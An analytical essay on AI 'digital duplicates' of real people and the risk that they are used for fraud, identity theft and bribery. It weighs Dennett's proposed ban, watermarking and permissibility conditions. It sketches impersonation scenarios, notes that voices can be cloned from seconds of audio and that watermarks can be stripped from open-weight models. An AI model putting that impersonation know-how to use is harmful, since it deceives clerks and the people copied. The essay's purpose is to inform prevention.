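# Reducing the Risk of Fraud, Identity Theft and Bribery by Digital Duplicates of Real People

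## What digital duplicates are and how they can be misused

A digital duplicate is an AI system that recreates part of a particular real person (the "original"), such as their voice, face, writing or judgement, and that can act without that person's direct control. Influencers sell conversations with chatbot versions of themselves, people with terminal illnesses leave talking versions of themselves to their families, and some businesses use duplicates as stand-ins in meetings. Criminals use the same techniques to pose as other people. Many of the people and companies at risk never bought or agreed to a duplicate. They include a clerk who takes a call from a familiar voice, the person whose voice was copied, and a company that loses a contract because a competitor paid a bribe. Positions on what developers owe them range from a complete ban on duplicates to leaving the matter to the police,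 banks and other institutions that criminals attack.

### Kinds of duplicate

In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm defined digital duplicates as partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. "Partial" means that a duplicate copies only some of a person's attributes. For example, a chatbot may reproduce someone's opinions but have no voice. "Semi-autonomous" means that it can act without constant human control, which excludes a video game character that a player fully controls, even if it has the player's face. The person must also exist or have existed, so an AI version of Paul McCartney is a duplicate, but an AI pop star with an invented name and biography is not.

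Cognitive duplicates recreate how a person thinks or answers, usually as a chatbot. Visual and auditory duplicates recreate how a person looks, moves or sounds. A voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, is a borderline case. It has no autonomy if a scammer types every sentence, but it becomes a full duplicate when combined with a language model that generates the words. The voice is the same in both cases, so evidence about simple voice clones is still relevant to what fuller duplicates could do.

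Atay Kozlovski, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, sorts digital duplicates by whether the person copied is alive and whether that person consented. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives examples of all four combinations.

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Living original** | Authorised AI replica: CarynAI, a chatbot of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that charged fans up to $1 a minute | Unauthorised deepfake: cloned voices of a man's parents in a fake hostage call |
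| **Dead original** | Legacy avatar: Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, supplied voice recordings and 150 personal stories for his family | Posthumous recreation: classroom chatbots of Anne Frank or Abraham Lincoln |

Consent does much more for the person being duplicated than for everyone else. Even a duplicate made with that person's full agreement can be stolen, or used by that person for dishonest ends.

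### How people make duplicates

A cognitive duplicate normally starts from a general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT. The builder can prompt the model by putting material about the person into the text it processes before each reply, with an instruction to answer as that person would. This leaves the model unchanged. Alternatively, the builder can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the person's own texts and so changing the numerical parameters that determine its output. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, describe prompting as the dominant method because it needs no extra training. Fine-tuning can bring the model closer to the person but takes far more computation. Over a long conversation, a prompted model often drifts out of character and contradicts its earlier statements.

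In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, the bioethicist Hazem Zohny (2025) concludes that making a duplicate will take little technical expertise or effort. Zohny points out that a language model can even conduct the interviews that supply the biographical material.

Voice cloning needs far less data than it once did, largely because of speaker embeddings, whose history *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that characterises a voice. Engineers train a network to tell speakers apart, which teaches it to produce these numbers from a recording. A speech synthesiser can then use them to speak any text in that voice, without being retrained for the new speaker. Current systems can do this from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). Someone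 with a few minutes of audio can also fine-tune the synthesiser on it, an older method that *RVCBench* (2026) distinguishes from cloning without retraining.

*How to Build Digital Humans?*, a survey of the field by Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026), describes three stages in duplicating a face or body. First, the developer trains a model on images of many people so that it learns what humans generally look like. A user then supplies material on one person, anything from a single photograph to video from several cameras, and the model fills in whatever the material does not show. Finally, a stream of control signals, such as facial expressions and poses, animates the result, ideally in real time. The first stage needs the most resources, but the developer only has to do it once. In a combined duplicate, a language model writes the reply, the cloned voice speaks it and the animated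 face moves with it.

### How close the copies come

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested whether a cloned voice passes for its owner's. Listeners heard pairs of recordings, drawn from 100 public figures, and judged whether both came from the same person. They answered "same" 69% of the time when both recordings were genuine and from one speaker, 59% when one was genuine and the other was a commercial system's clone of that speaker, and 26% when both were genuine but from different people. In nearly four fifths of the trials, the listener did not identify the first speaker, so the results mostly reflect how people judge unfamiliar voices. They are weaker evidence of whether a clone would fool an employee who talks to the boss every day.

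In a harder test, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared voice clones from freely downloadable systems with real recordings. Listeners heard a real clip from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, then chose which was real. They chose the clone from the best system, Qwen3-TTS, in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method; perfect imitation would give 50%. Clones from three other systems were chosen in at most 9% of rounds. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three listeners. The listeners said the clones lacked background noise and breathing, and kept too steady a pace. Unlike these listeners, the victim of a fraudulent phone call has no genuine clip for comparison and does not know to expect a fake.

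Cognitive duplicates are harder to score, because it is less obvious what counts as a match. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested one of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who was then still alive. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 articles, as Schwitzgebel (2025) recounts in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. They then put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, collecting four answers per question from the model without discarding the bad ones. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The experiment's report, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), states that 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80%. Participants without a philosophical background did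 no better than chance, according to Karpus and Strasser (2025) in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*.

The experts did badly on one question, which asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. The model answered yes, in line with what Dennett had argued for most of his career, but Dennett himself, who had grown sceptical of AI late in life, answered no. Eleven of the 25 experts picked the model's answer and five picked his. Schwitzgebel concludes that a duplicate is a snapshot of a person, or an average over time. Knowing the real person well may also be an unreliable way to catch an impostor, since the experts' knowledge of Dennett misled them here. GPT-3 is now very old, and nothing in the result suggests a limit on what later models can do.

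Dennett had agreed to all this on the condition that no third party would get access to the model and that it would not be kept after his death. Karpus and Strasser report that the team deleted it after he died, and note that the arrangement fits the conditions for permissible use that Danaher and Nyholm proposed.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, measured how closely a language model's answers match those of ordinary people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on everything from their childhood to their politics. The researchers put each transcript into the prompt of a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version) and had it answer, as that person, 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire. The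 participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

The duplicates gave the person's own answer 69.4% of the time with the interview alone, and 72.8% with the person's replies to other survey questions added. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a duplicate's accuracy by that last figure. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 then means the duplicate matches the person as well as the person does two weeks later. On this scale the duplicates score 0.87 and 0.92. The widely quoted 85% from the study's original version is also such a ratio. It sounds more impressive than it is, because choosing the most common answer for everybody, with no knowledge of the individual, was right 59.3% of the time, or 0.75 on this scale.

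Still, the interviews helped, and a small part of each was enough. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But in games with real money, the duplicates predicted people's choices no better than the group average did.

Other researchers have found much weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built duplicates from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the same people and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between person and duplicate was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The duplicates' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only basic facts such as age, education and party. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly suggests that a model can keep its average error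 low by staying close to what people in general would answer, without capturing anyone in particular. Park and colleagues checked for this in their revised study and found that their richest duplicates agreed with their own person more often (73%) than with a generic simulation (64%). Park's and Peng's teams used different models and materials, and Peng's team asked about situations far removed from the original questionnaire, so both results may well be right. Duplicates seem to do better on attitudes the person has already partly explained than on new situations.

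That is a poor basis for letting a duplicate approve payments, but it does little to protect the target of a fraud. A swindler only needs a duplicate that can pass for the original in a short exchange with someone who has no reason to be suspicious. The duplicate doesn't have to predict how the original would behave in an unfamiliar experiment.

### Identity theft, fraud and bribery

Legal definitions of identity theft, fraud and bribery differ between countries, but the core elements are fairly similar. Identity theft is using another person's name, likeness or credentials for gain or to cause harm. Fraud is deceiving someone to obtain money, property or another advantage. Bribery is offering, giving, requesting or accepting something of value to influence how a person carries out a duty, in public office or in business.

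People who use digital duplicates to steal an identity usually do so to commit fraud. Bribery is different because the briber and the official may both know what is happening and want it to happen. A duplicate can play a part in bribery in three ways.

- **Asking for the bribe.** A criminal runs a duplicate of a licensing official, which telephones an applicant and suggests a payment to speed things up. The official knows nothing about it and the criminal keeps the money. This is really a fraud in the shape of a bribe, and it has a nasty advantage for the criminal: a victim who believed he was bribing an official is unlikely to go to the police.
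- **Carrying the offer.** Someone who wants to bribe an official, but also wants distance from the offer, lets a duplicate make it. If the official objects, the briber can blame a malfunction. Language models do produce false and unwanted statements, so the excuse is not absurd.
- **Faking the evidence.** Nobody offers or takes a bribe. A criminal fabricates a recording in which an official accepts one, then demands money to keep it private or releases it to ruin the official's reputation. The crime here is extortion or defamation, and it needs no autonomy at all, just a convincing voice or face.

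### An executive's duplicate

Suppose a firm sells duplicates of executives. It prompts a language model with a customer's emails and meeting notes, clones the customer's voice, animates their face and connects the result to their mailbox and calendar. The duplicate joins routine calls and answers routine email. One customer is the finance director of a construction company. She has consented, and her colleagues know they will sometimes deal with her duplicate.

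An outsider could make his own copy of her without using the firm's product. He could take her voice from a conference talk posted online, prompt an openly available model with her published interviews, and have the copy call an accounts clerk about an urgent payment to a new supplier. The firm has no control over any of this unless the outsider uses its product as a source. Zohny notes that a person with access to a duplicate can question it at length, record the answers and train a new model on them.

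A thief might instead trick the director into revealing her password and take over the authorised duplicate. The thief then doesn't need to forge anything, because the messages come from her real mailbox, which holds her earlier correspondence, and the duplicate joins calls where colleagues expect it. Her colleagues know they are talking to a duplicate, but not who is giving it instructions.

The director herself may also be the wrongdoer. Suppose her company is bidding for a city contract, and she instructs the duplicate to mention to the procurement officer, during an ordinary call, that a well-paid consultancy will be available after the decision. No one has stolen anything or impersonated anyone. If the officer reports the call, the director can claim that the software made up the offer. The main evidence against her is then her instruction, if the firm kept a record of it.

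## Ban the making of counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett, whose digital double Schwitzgebel's team deleted after he died, argued in a May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* that it should be a crime to make AI systems that pass for human. He called such systems "counterfeit people".

Dennett compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. Societies have treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime from the outset, he wrote, because it undermines the trust they depend on. People also rely on knowing whether they are dealing with a person. When something talks sensibly, they almost automatically adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. He thought even experts could hardly resist this. The habit was fairly safe while only people could hold a conversation. AI now lets anybody make fakes that pass for real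 people in many digital settings, so Dennett concluded that the law should forbid both making them and passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money.

Dennett also made a political argument, which fills much of the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. Powerful companies and governments could use counterfeit people to hold citizens' attention and play on their fears. Citizens would then adopt the opinions chosen for them, or stop paying attention altogether, and democracy would lose the informed consent he thought it depends on. In a critical essay, John Danaher notes how quickly Dennett moves from trust to freedom to the survival of civilisation, which makes it hard to say what the ban is mainly for. For fraud and identity theft, the argument from trust matters most, because a clerk who can't tell whether the boss is really calling can be deceived even in a healthy democracy.

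"Counterfeit people" and digital duplicates overlap only partly. A sales bot with an invented name and life story is a counterfeit person if customers think it is human, even though it copies nobody. Michael Bommer's legacy avatar copies a real man, but his family know it is an avatar. A ban like the one Dennett proposes would therefore apply to far more than identity theft, and might still not cover some duplicates.

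### How Dennett would enforce the ban

Dennett modelled his proposal on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes. Colour photocopiers detect the pattern and will not copy the note. He wanted the output of AI systems to carry a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, that would be similarly hard to remove. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that looks for the signal and interrupts the fake with a warning. Anyone who disabled a watermark, or passed on technology with the watermark removed, would face "horrific penalties". AI companies would also be strictly liable for any misuse of their products, and of whatever others built with them, so nobody would have to prove negligence or evil intent.

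Under the plan, if the outsider called the clerk using a voice cloned from the finance director's conference talk, the clerk's phone would interrupt the call to warn that the voice was synthetic. If the outsider had removed the watermark, he would have committed a serious crime before asking for any money, and the developer of the voice-cloning model would owe the construction company its losses. The developer would have to pay even if it had been careful and the outsider had used an app that someone else built on its model. Liability on that scale might well stop companies from releasing voice-cloning models at all.

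Dennett's ban has an advantage over ordinary fraud law, which mostly applies after someone has tried to cheat a victim. It would let the police act before a counterfeit person is used for fraud, just as many countries make it a crime to own equipment for forging money so that the police can act before any false notes circulate.

### Two later calls for prohibition

Gary Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, applies Dennett's proposal to the United States. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wants Congress to forbid anyone from presenting machine output as human. The law would bar chatbots from using the first person. It would also require a living person's express consent for deepfakes of their voice or image, with exceptions for cases such as obvious parody. Marcus says the country must develop the means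 to enforce these rules, but does not say what those means are.

His proposal is milder than Dennett's in one way, because it allows people to license copies of their own face and voice, but its rule about the first person is stricter. With her consent, the finance director's duplicate could look and sound like her, but it could not say "I'll send you the contract tomorrow". Taken literally, the rule would end most conversational duplicates, including those nobody mistakes for a human being.

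Marcus argues that the matter is urgent because convincing fake video is cheap and because OpenClaw, an AI agent, can telephone people and pretend to be human. He also mentions a Canadian, known to him through a friend, who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a scam that used a deepfake video of Mark Carney, the prime minister. This is a second-hand account of one victim. The scammers were also already breaking the law, so a new law would have helped only if it had prevented them from getting the deepfake tool.

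The philosopher Matti Häyry and the podcaster Amanda Sukenick make a still stronger claim, which is the title of their commentary, *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025). They were replying to *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a language model adapted to a person's authorised texts might in some sense extend that person's life or impact.

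Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into the world, offers little support for a ban meant to prevent fraud. Häyry and Sukenick are known for defending this view, and they cite that work in their commentary. Their earlier paper, *Imposing a Lifestyle* (2023), rejects four familiar arguments for antinatalism, including the argument that nobody can consent to being born, and offers a new one. Häyry's *Virtual reality as an alternative to reproduction* (2025) also works from the rule "Do not contribute to the production of suffering". An objection to duplicates based on that rule would apply only to those that can suffer, even if nobody ever used them dishonestly. It would not cover a voice clone that feels nothing but is used to empty a bank account.

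### Objections to Dennett's argument

The philosopher Tim Sommers objects that the harms Dennett cites do not need advanced AI. A reader commenting on the philosopher Eric Schliesser's essay *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) made a similar point, that human swindlers already use dating apps to talk lonely people out of their money. This is a good objection to treating AI as the origin of manipulation, but it is weaker when applied to the impersonation of a particular person, because few swindlers can imitate a finance director well enough to fool her own staff, and a voice clone gives all of them that ability. How much this matters depends on how much more fraud happens because of duplicates, which Dennett did not try to estimate.

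Other critics accused Dennett of contradicting himself. For decades he had argued that if treating a system as having beliefs reliably predicts what it does, then it has beliefs in the only sense that matters. On that view, a chatbot that can be predicted this way seems to have real beliefs, so it is odd to call it counterfeit. But as one commenter on Daily Nous replied, Dennett never held that everything with beliefs is a person. Danaher also rejects the accusation, partly because powerful people could misuse an army of artificial persons even if each had a mind. The dispute hardly matters in a case of identity theft, because even if the outsider's copy of the finance director had a mind, it would not be the finance director, and the clerk would still have sent the money to a thief.

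Schliesser doubts Dennett's account of democracy. Schliesser argues that no large society runs on the informed consent of its citizens, and that democracies get by because parties, the press, interest groups and government departments make up for what individual voters don't know. The powerful have also controlled much of the public's attention for at least a century. If Schliesser is right, Dennett's most alarming prediction loses much of its support, but the argument from trust is unaffected.

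Danaher asks why so many educated people find counterfeit people frightening. Several early studies of generative AI at work found that less skilled workers gained the most from it, while some found that highly skilled workers gained little. Danaher suggests that academics and other members of a "cognitive elite" may fear losing their advantage, and may present that fear as a concern for civilisation. He admits that this is speculation, that the studies cover only certain tasks, and that the companies that own the AI may gain the most. He also concedes that his suggestion does not answer Dennett's other worries.

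The charge of self-interest doesn't refute the arguments, since a self-interested person can still be right, and the accounts clerk who takes the fake call is unlikely to belong to the cognitive elite. Danaher also says that AI threatens freedom mainly in ways unrelated to its resemblance to people. That may be true of politics, but impersonation does harm because of the resemblance.

### Whether software can be controlled like currency

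Schliesser also questions the history behind the comparison with money. In his account, counterfeiting mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control over the currency in which he collected taxes and paid his debts. Counterfeit money sometimes helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. As power moved to parliaments in the nineteenth century, states abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting and gradually reduced the other penalties.

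Tim Worstall, commenting on the essay, separates two crimes that this history treats as one. Some counterfeiters made coins from cheaper metal, which destroyed confidence in money. Others used the proper metal but bypassed the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. A cloned voice used to request an urgent payment resembles the cheap coin, because the victim gets nothing of value in return. An accurate but unauthorised chatbot of a celebrity is more like the unofficial coin made of proper metal, because the fans may get what they wanted while the celebrity loses control and income. Schliesser's history is therefore a reason to doubt that every counterfeit person does the same kind of harm, and an argument against horrific penalties. It is a weak argument against prohibition itself, since forging money is still a crime.

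The more practical question is whether the controls that work on banknotes would also work on software. Three features of banknotes make those controls much more effective.

- **Few issuers.** A central bank decides what a genuine note looks like and can redesign it when forgers catch up. No institution issues human voices and faces, and nobody can redesign the finance director's voice after a thief has copied it.
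- **Physical copies.** A forger has to print every note and get someone to accept it, and the police can seize the stock. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and one voice clone can make thousands of calls. Dennett saw this himself, and warned that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.
- **Cooperative equipment makers.** Relatively few companies make colour copiers, and they can build in the detector before selling the machine. The companies that run voice cloning as an online service are in a similar position, because the customer never gets hold of the model. Where a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, as with the voice cloners that Baroudi and colleagues tested, a user can remove the step that adds the watermark.

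Dennett's plan for the receiving end looks more promising. A small number of companies make the operating systems of most phones, and governments could order them to install a detector. But the detector needs a watermark to detect, and the watermark is on the fake, where the forger has every reason to remove it. The rings that stop copiers are on genuine banknotes, so a forger who wants a faithful copy has to reproduce them. This difference matters more than the number of manufacturers. Worse, once people are used to warnings, a call without one will seem more trustworthy than it does today.

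A closer equivalent of the banknote would put the mark on genuine people. The director's phone could attach a cryptographic signature to her calls, and the clerk's phone could give a warning when a call supposedly from her lacked one. This would not depend on the faker's honesty. But if it were extended to all communication, everyone would have to prove who they are before anyone listened to them. That is close to what Schliesser fears most about an overreaction, that governments trying to catch every false person would build a surveillance society and lose the benefits of open networks. He still wants governments to begin drafting careful laws immediately, and points out that people already put up with passwords, identity cards and two-factor verification. A signature for payment requests inside one company would be a similar inconvenience.

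A ban would still bind companies with offices, customers and bank accounts. This would remove the most convenient tools from the market and make counterfeits harder for amateurs to produce. It would be least effective against organised criminals who can run a downloaded model themselves.

### Whether a ban on undisclosed duplicates would be enough

Dennett called for outlawing the creation of counterfeit people, yet most of his plan concerns labelling. A warning on phones and televisions would have little point if the systems that trigger it were not supposed to exist. The most natural reading is that a system that reliably identifies itself as AI doesn't pass for human and so isn't counterfeit. On this reading, Dennett wanted a ban on undisclosed AI, with very heavy penalties, rather than a ban on duplicates. This fits his own conduct, since he had agreed to a duplicate of himself on the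 condition that outsiders could not use it. Some jurisdictions, including California, already require certain bots to identify themselves.

Disclosure would answer the argument from trust, as far as people complied, but it would not fully answer the political argument. If the intentional stance is as hard to resist as Dennett believed, people will still adopt it toward a chatbot that is labelled as one. Schliesser recalls the Google engineer who became convinced that a chatbot was sentient, and that engineer knew he was talking to software. An openly artificial companion could still exploit a lonely person's fears.

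Disclosure would not prevent every crime involving duplicates either. It would help the clerk who gets a call from the outsider's copy of the finance director, but it would not stop a thief who takes over the director's authorised duplicate, because her colleagues already know they are talking to a duplicate. It also would not stop the director from having her duplicate hint at a bribe, because the procurement officer already knows a duplicate is speaking and the director can still blame the software. Only a ban on authorised duplicates would rule out both cases, and even then the director could use another go-between to hint at the bribe.

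Such a ban would also eliminate duplicates that seem to harm nobody. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, authorised a chatbot based on his writings and interviews. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) reports that it went public in the autumn of 2024 and that by December people in 100 countries had sent it more than 70,000 messages. The site calls it Peter Singer AI, so users can see that it isn't Singer. Supporters of a total ban would have to justify losing this chatbot and Bommer's avatar to prevent account takeovers and deniable bribes. The developer might be able to make these abuses harder in other ways, such as stronger login checks and a record of who gave each instruction.

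## Permit duplicates only under conditions

Danaher and Nyholm reject a general ban on digital duplicates and argue that making and using one is permissible when five conditions hold. They call this the minimally viable permissibility principle. They wanted the least contentious principle they could find, one that people could accept whatever their moral theory. If developers can meet these conditions in practice, Dennett's case for outlawing all duplicates is weaker.

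Danaher (2024), in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, gives the principle in full. A duplicate is permissible in any context in which:

- the original gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it produces at least some minimal positive value;
- the people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone reduces its harms and risks appropriately;
- nothing about the situation requires the original's real presence.

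Meeting all five conditions is sufficient to make a duplicate permissible, but not necessary. A duplicate that fails one of them might still be permissible for some other reason. Danaher and Nyholm suggest, for example, that researchers might be justified in duplicating a recently dead politician who never consented.

Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, describe the conditions as minimum requirements and conclude that nobody should make a duplicate that fails them. This is stricter than the rule proposed by Danaher and Nyholm, who offered the conditions as sufficient. But Danaher and Nyholm partly invite the stricter reading, because they also say that a duplicate becomes more clearly permissible the better it satisfies the conditions, and more impermissible the worse it does. The claim about impermissibility doesn't follow from a list of sufficient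 conditions.

Danaher and Nyholm think the duplicate of Dennett met all five conditions and so was permissible, but they say the principle can't be used to decide whether making it was a good idea.

### Consent and value

To give informed consent, the original must know who is making the duplicate and for what purpose. Ticking a box under unread terms and conditions would not be enough. Danaher and Nyholm add that the original should be able to try the duplicate before anyone else gets it, and to veto its release. The original can withdraw consent at any time, and the developer must ask again before changing what the duplicate is or does.

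Withdrawing consent is difficult if somebody else owns the duplicate. In many countries, employers automatically own the intellectual property their employees create, and Danaher and Nyholm worry that an employer could keep using a worker's duplicate after firing the worker. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, argue that the person copied should be the duplicate's moral and legal owner. Fenwick and Jurcys similarly want people to have enforceable rights over the data behind their duplicates, which companies could not use unless the person opted in. They complain that the five conditions leave out ownership, technical design and enforcement. (Jurcys co-founded a personal data technology company, so he may have a commercial interest in such rules.)

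Owning her duplicate would help a finance director who changes jobs and wants it deleted. Ownership would do less to prevent fraud or bribery, because thieves ignore property rights and a director who wants her duplicate to hint at a bribe already controls it.

Danaher and Nyholm also consider someone who makes a duplicate of his boss at home, just to vent his frustration. They argue that this differs from throwing darts at her picture because a duplicate requires much more personal data than a picture, and he may not be able to keep it private. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) adds that a user can question an interactive copy repeatedly, while the person it represents may not know and has no say in the terms. A swindler could use such a private copy to rehearse a call.

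The value condition is very easy to meet. A duplicate of yourself that you talk to because it amuses you would pass. A fraudster's duplicate of somebody else would fail, even if it earns him a living. Danaher and Nyholm accept that the money has value from his point of view, but they count only value that can be endorsed from an objective standpoint. His profit is his victim's loss, so an impartial observer has no reason to count it as a benefit.

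This rules out the fraudster's use of a duplicate, but it does little to restrict the developer who sold him the tool. A voice-cloning service has many honest customers, so it has positive value even if some are thieves. The consent condition doesn't fill this gap because it covers only the person being duplicated. Nobody asks the accounts clerk whether she agrees to work in a company where a familiar voice may be synthetic. She has to rely on mitigation and on the transparency condition, which a criminal will break.

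### The mitigation condition

Danaher and Nyholm deliberately left the word "appropriate" vague, and they discuss several problems it raises, including which risks count. Their list of potential harms runs from identity theft, which they regard as probable and concrete, to a decline in the value of being a unique individual. The effect on individuality is much more speculative, and nobody knows how to prevent it, so requiring developers to do so would ask too much. Fraud and identity theft are therefore among the clearest cases for mitigation.

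They say less about how far to reduce a risk. Since no one can reduce every risk to zero, they suggest that a risk matrix, which sorts risks by probability and severity, could help people decide how much reduction is enough.

By default, they hold that the party with the most control over the duplicate's effects must do the work, because that party can break the link between the duplicate and the harm. This is sometimes the user and sometimes the company that runs the platform. They allow exceptions in which the burden falls on whoever benefits most or can best pay. This could be an employer that asks its staff to use duplicates, or a government that can afford extra cybersecurity.

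The default works well for the firm that sells the finance director's duplicate and runs it on its own servers. It works badly for a stolen account, because the thief then has the most control and a duty to prevent his own crime would be pointless. It also has an awkward result for open weights, because a company that publishes a voice-cloning model this way gives up most of its control and so would escape most of the burden. The exceptions might restore that burden, but Danaher and Nyholm offer no rule for choosing between them and the default.

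Danaher and Nyholm suspect that mitigating the risks is the hardest of the five conditions to satisfy and the biggest obstacle to permissible use. They fear that the person duplicated or the developer will easily lose control of a duplicate, because digital files are so easy to copy and share. They say they are not qualified to judge whether cybersecurity or "kill" switches could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In his own summary, Danaher says that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate appropriately. The principle is therefore less permissive than it first appears.

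### Duplicates of Holocaust survivors

In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) apply the five conditions to a high-stakes case in which the people involved mostly mean well. Museums already have interactive recordings of Holocaust survivors. When a visitor asks a question, software finds the closest answer among clips the survivor recorded. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine replacing these recordings with a duplicate that generates new answers in the survivor's voice, with matching video, and they examine the harms to three groups.

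Eva Kor survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz as a child and later publicly forgave the Nazis, which many other survivors found hard to accept. A digital duplicate of her could distort her legacy by stressing her anger more than her forgiveness, or by presenting only her forgiveness. Using it in advertising or neo-Nazi propaganda could violate her dignity. The duplicate could also express opinions she never held on the Rwandan genocide or the war in Ukraine. Kozlovski and Makhortykh propose proper consent, filters that block unsuitable questions, and a clear division between her testimony and anything the model adds. For example, the duplicate could use "I" only when quoting her and attach a disclaimer to everything else.

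Visitors might believe false statements the duplicate makes up, or become too attached to it. A museum could address the false statements by briefing visitors beforehand, having trained guides check doubtful answers with them afterwards, and auditing the duplicate's answers from time to time. It could discourage attachment by limiting conversation length, stopping the duplicate from asking questions, and giving it no memory of earlier visits.

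The third group is the developers and museums, who may face blame or a defamation suit for output they did not foresee. One chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, produced a statement of regret for the "terrible acts" committed under his command. Kozlovski and Makhortykh attribute such output partly to developers, who choose the training data, the filters and the duplicate's purpose. Their remedy for this group is the weakest of the three, because they expect good practice to emerge as the technology matures, which is of little use to a museum that has to decide now.

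Many of these measures make the duplicate less convincing. A disclaimer interrupts the story, and a duplicate that forgets every visitor is a poor imitation of a survivor. Kozlovski and Makhortykh accept this drawback, but it undermines part of the duplicate's purpose, which was to come as close as possible to meeting a living witness.

They also doubt two of the other conditions, informed consent and minimal value. Elderly survivors may not fully understand the technology, and it is unclear whether anyone can give informed consent to answers that nobody can predict. The finance director is younger and presumably knows more about software, but she can't predict her duplicate's answers either. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider minimal value too weak a requirement for such a sensitive subject, and would weigh the benefits against the risks instead.

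It is uncertain how much of this applies to crime. They name identity theft, fraud and blackmail among the risks that mitigation should cover, but concede that it may be unclear how to produce an effective plan. Their own measures mostly guard against mistakes in a museum or classroom, where visitors know they are talking to a duplicate and a guide may be standing nearby. A clerk who gets a fraudulent call has no guide to help her, and the caller won't tell her that she is talking to a duplicate.

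Realism matters less in business, though. A grieving family or a museum visitor may want a duplicate to feel like the person, but the finance director's colleagues mostly want to know whether the budget has changed. Her duplicate could tell them in an obviously artificial voice, and refer to her as "she", with little loss. That would make it much less useful to anyone who wanted to impersonate her.

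### Harm and proportionality

In September 2025, a group of experts met in Singapore to look for common ground on duplicates. The meeting led to Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, published in July 2026. Its 23 authors include Nyholm, Kozlovski and Schwitzgebel. The title of the preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), described the paper as "an International Ethical Consensus", and the published version changed this to "towards" one. The change is sensible, since agreement among 23 authors doesn't mean that everyone who works on the subject agrees.

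Hurshman and colleagues' framework has two tiers. Harm and proportionality come first, supported by four values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Much of this is familiar from Danaher and Nyholm, but they put mitigation alongside four other conditions, and a duplicate must meet all five to pass clearly. Hurshman and colleagues make harm central and let the weight of the other concerns vary between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment. They regard duplicates as tools for particular contexts and reject judging them as one general-purpose technology.

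Proportionality, in its usual sense, also demands more than minimal value. A duplicate that mildly amuses its owner has some value, but not enough to justify a serious risk to other people. Kozlovski and Makhortykh wanted a similar weighing of benefits and risks for survivors.

The most useful addition for preventing fraud is access, which the earlier principle has no separate condition for. The finance director's duplicate is much safer if only her immediate colleagues can talk to it, because strangers then can't train a copy on its answers, the danger Zohny described. Hurshman and colleagues had wider concerns than crime. The risks they name in their abstract are loss of privacy, misrepresentation, manipulation and the erosion of human relationships. Flexible weights make it easier for a developer to arrive at the answer it wants, because it may decide how much each value matters in its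 own field.

### Whether "appropriate" guides a developer

A developer told to mitigate the risks appropriately learns very little about how much security its duplicates need. If "appropriate" just means "enough to make the duplicate permissible", the condition is circular.

Vague standards can still be useful. The law of negligence in many countries requires "reasonable care", which is no more precise, but courts have clarified what it means by deciding many cases. Danaher and Nyholm intended their principle to work at a middle level, like the principles of bioethics, which doctors and ethics committees have to interpret case by case. There is no comparable body of decisions about duplicates yet. Until there is, one firm can protect an executive's duplicate with a password, another can demand a second confirmation for every unusual instruction, and both can call their measures appropriate.

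The word also has two possible meanings. It could mean that the developer has taken every measure one could fairly expect, or that the remaining risk is low enough. A careful developer can always meet the first standard, even with measures that barely work, but may find the second impossible to meet. Danaher and Nyholm seem to mean the second, because they worry that the nature of the technology might make mitigation impossible, and they write of reducing risk "to an acceptable level". On this reading, a developer's effort alone would not satisfy the condition.

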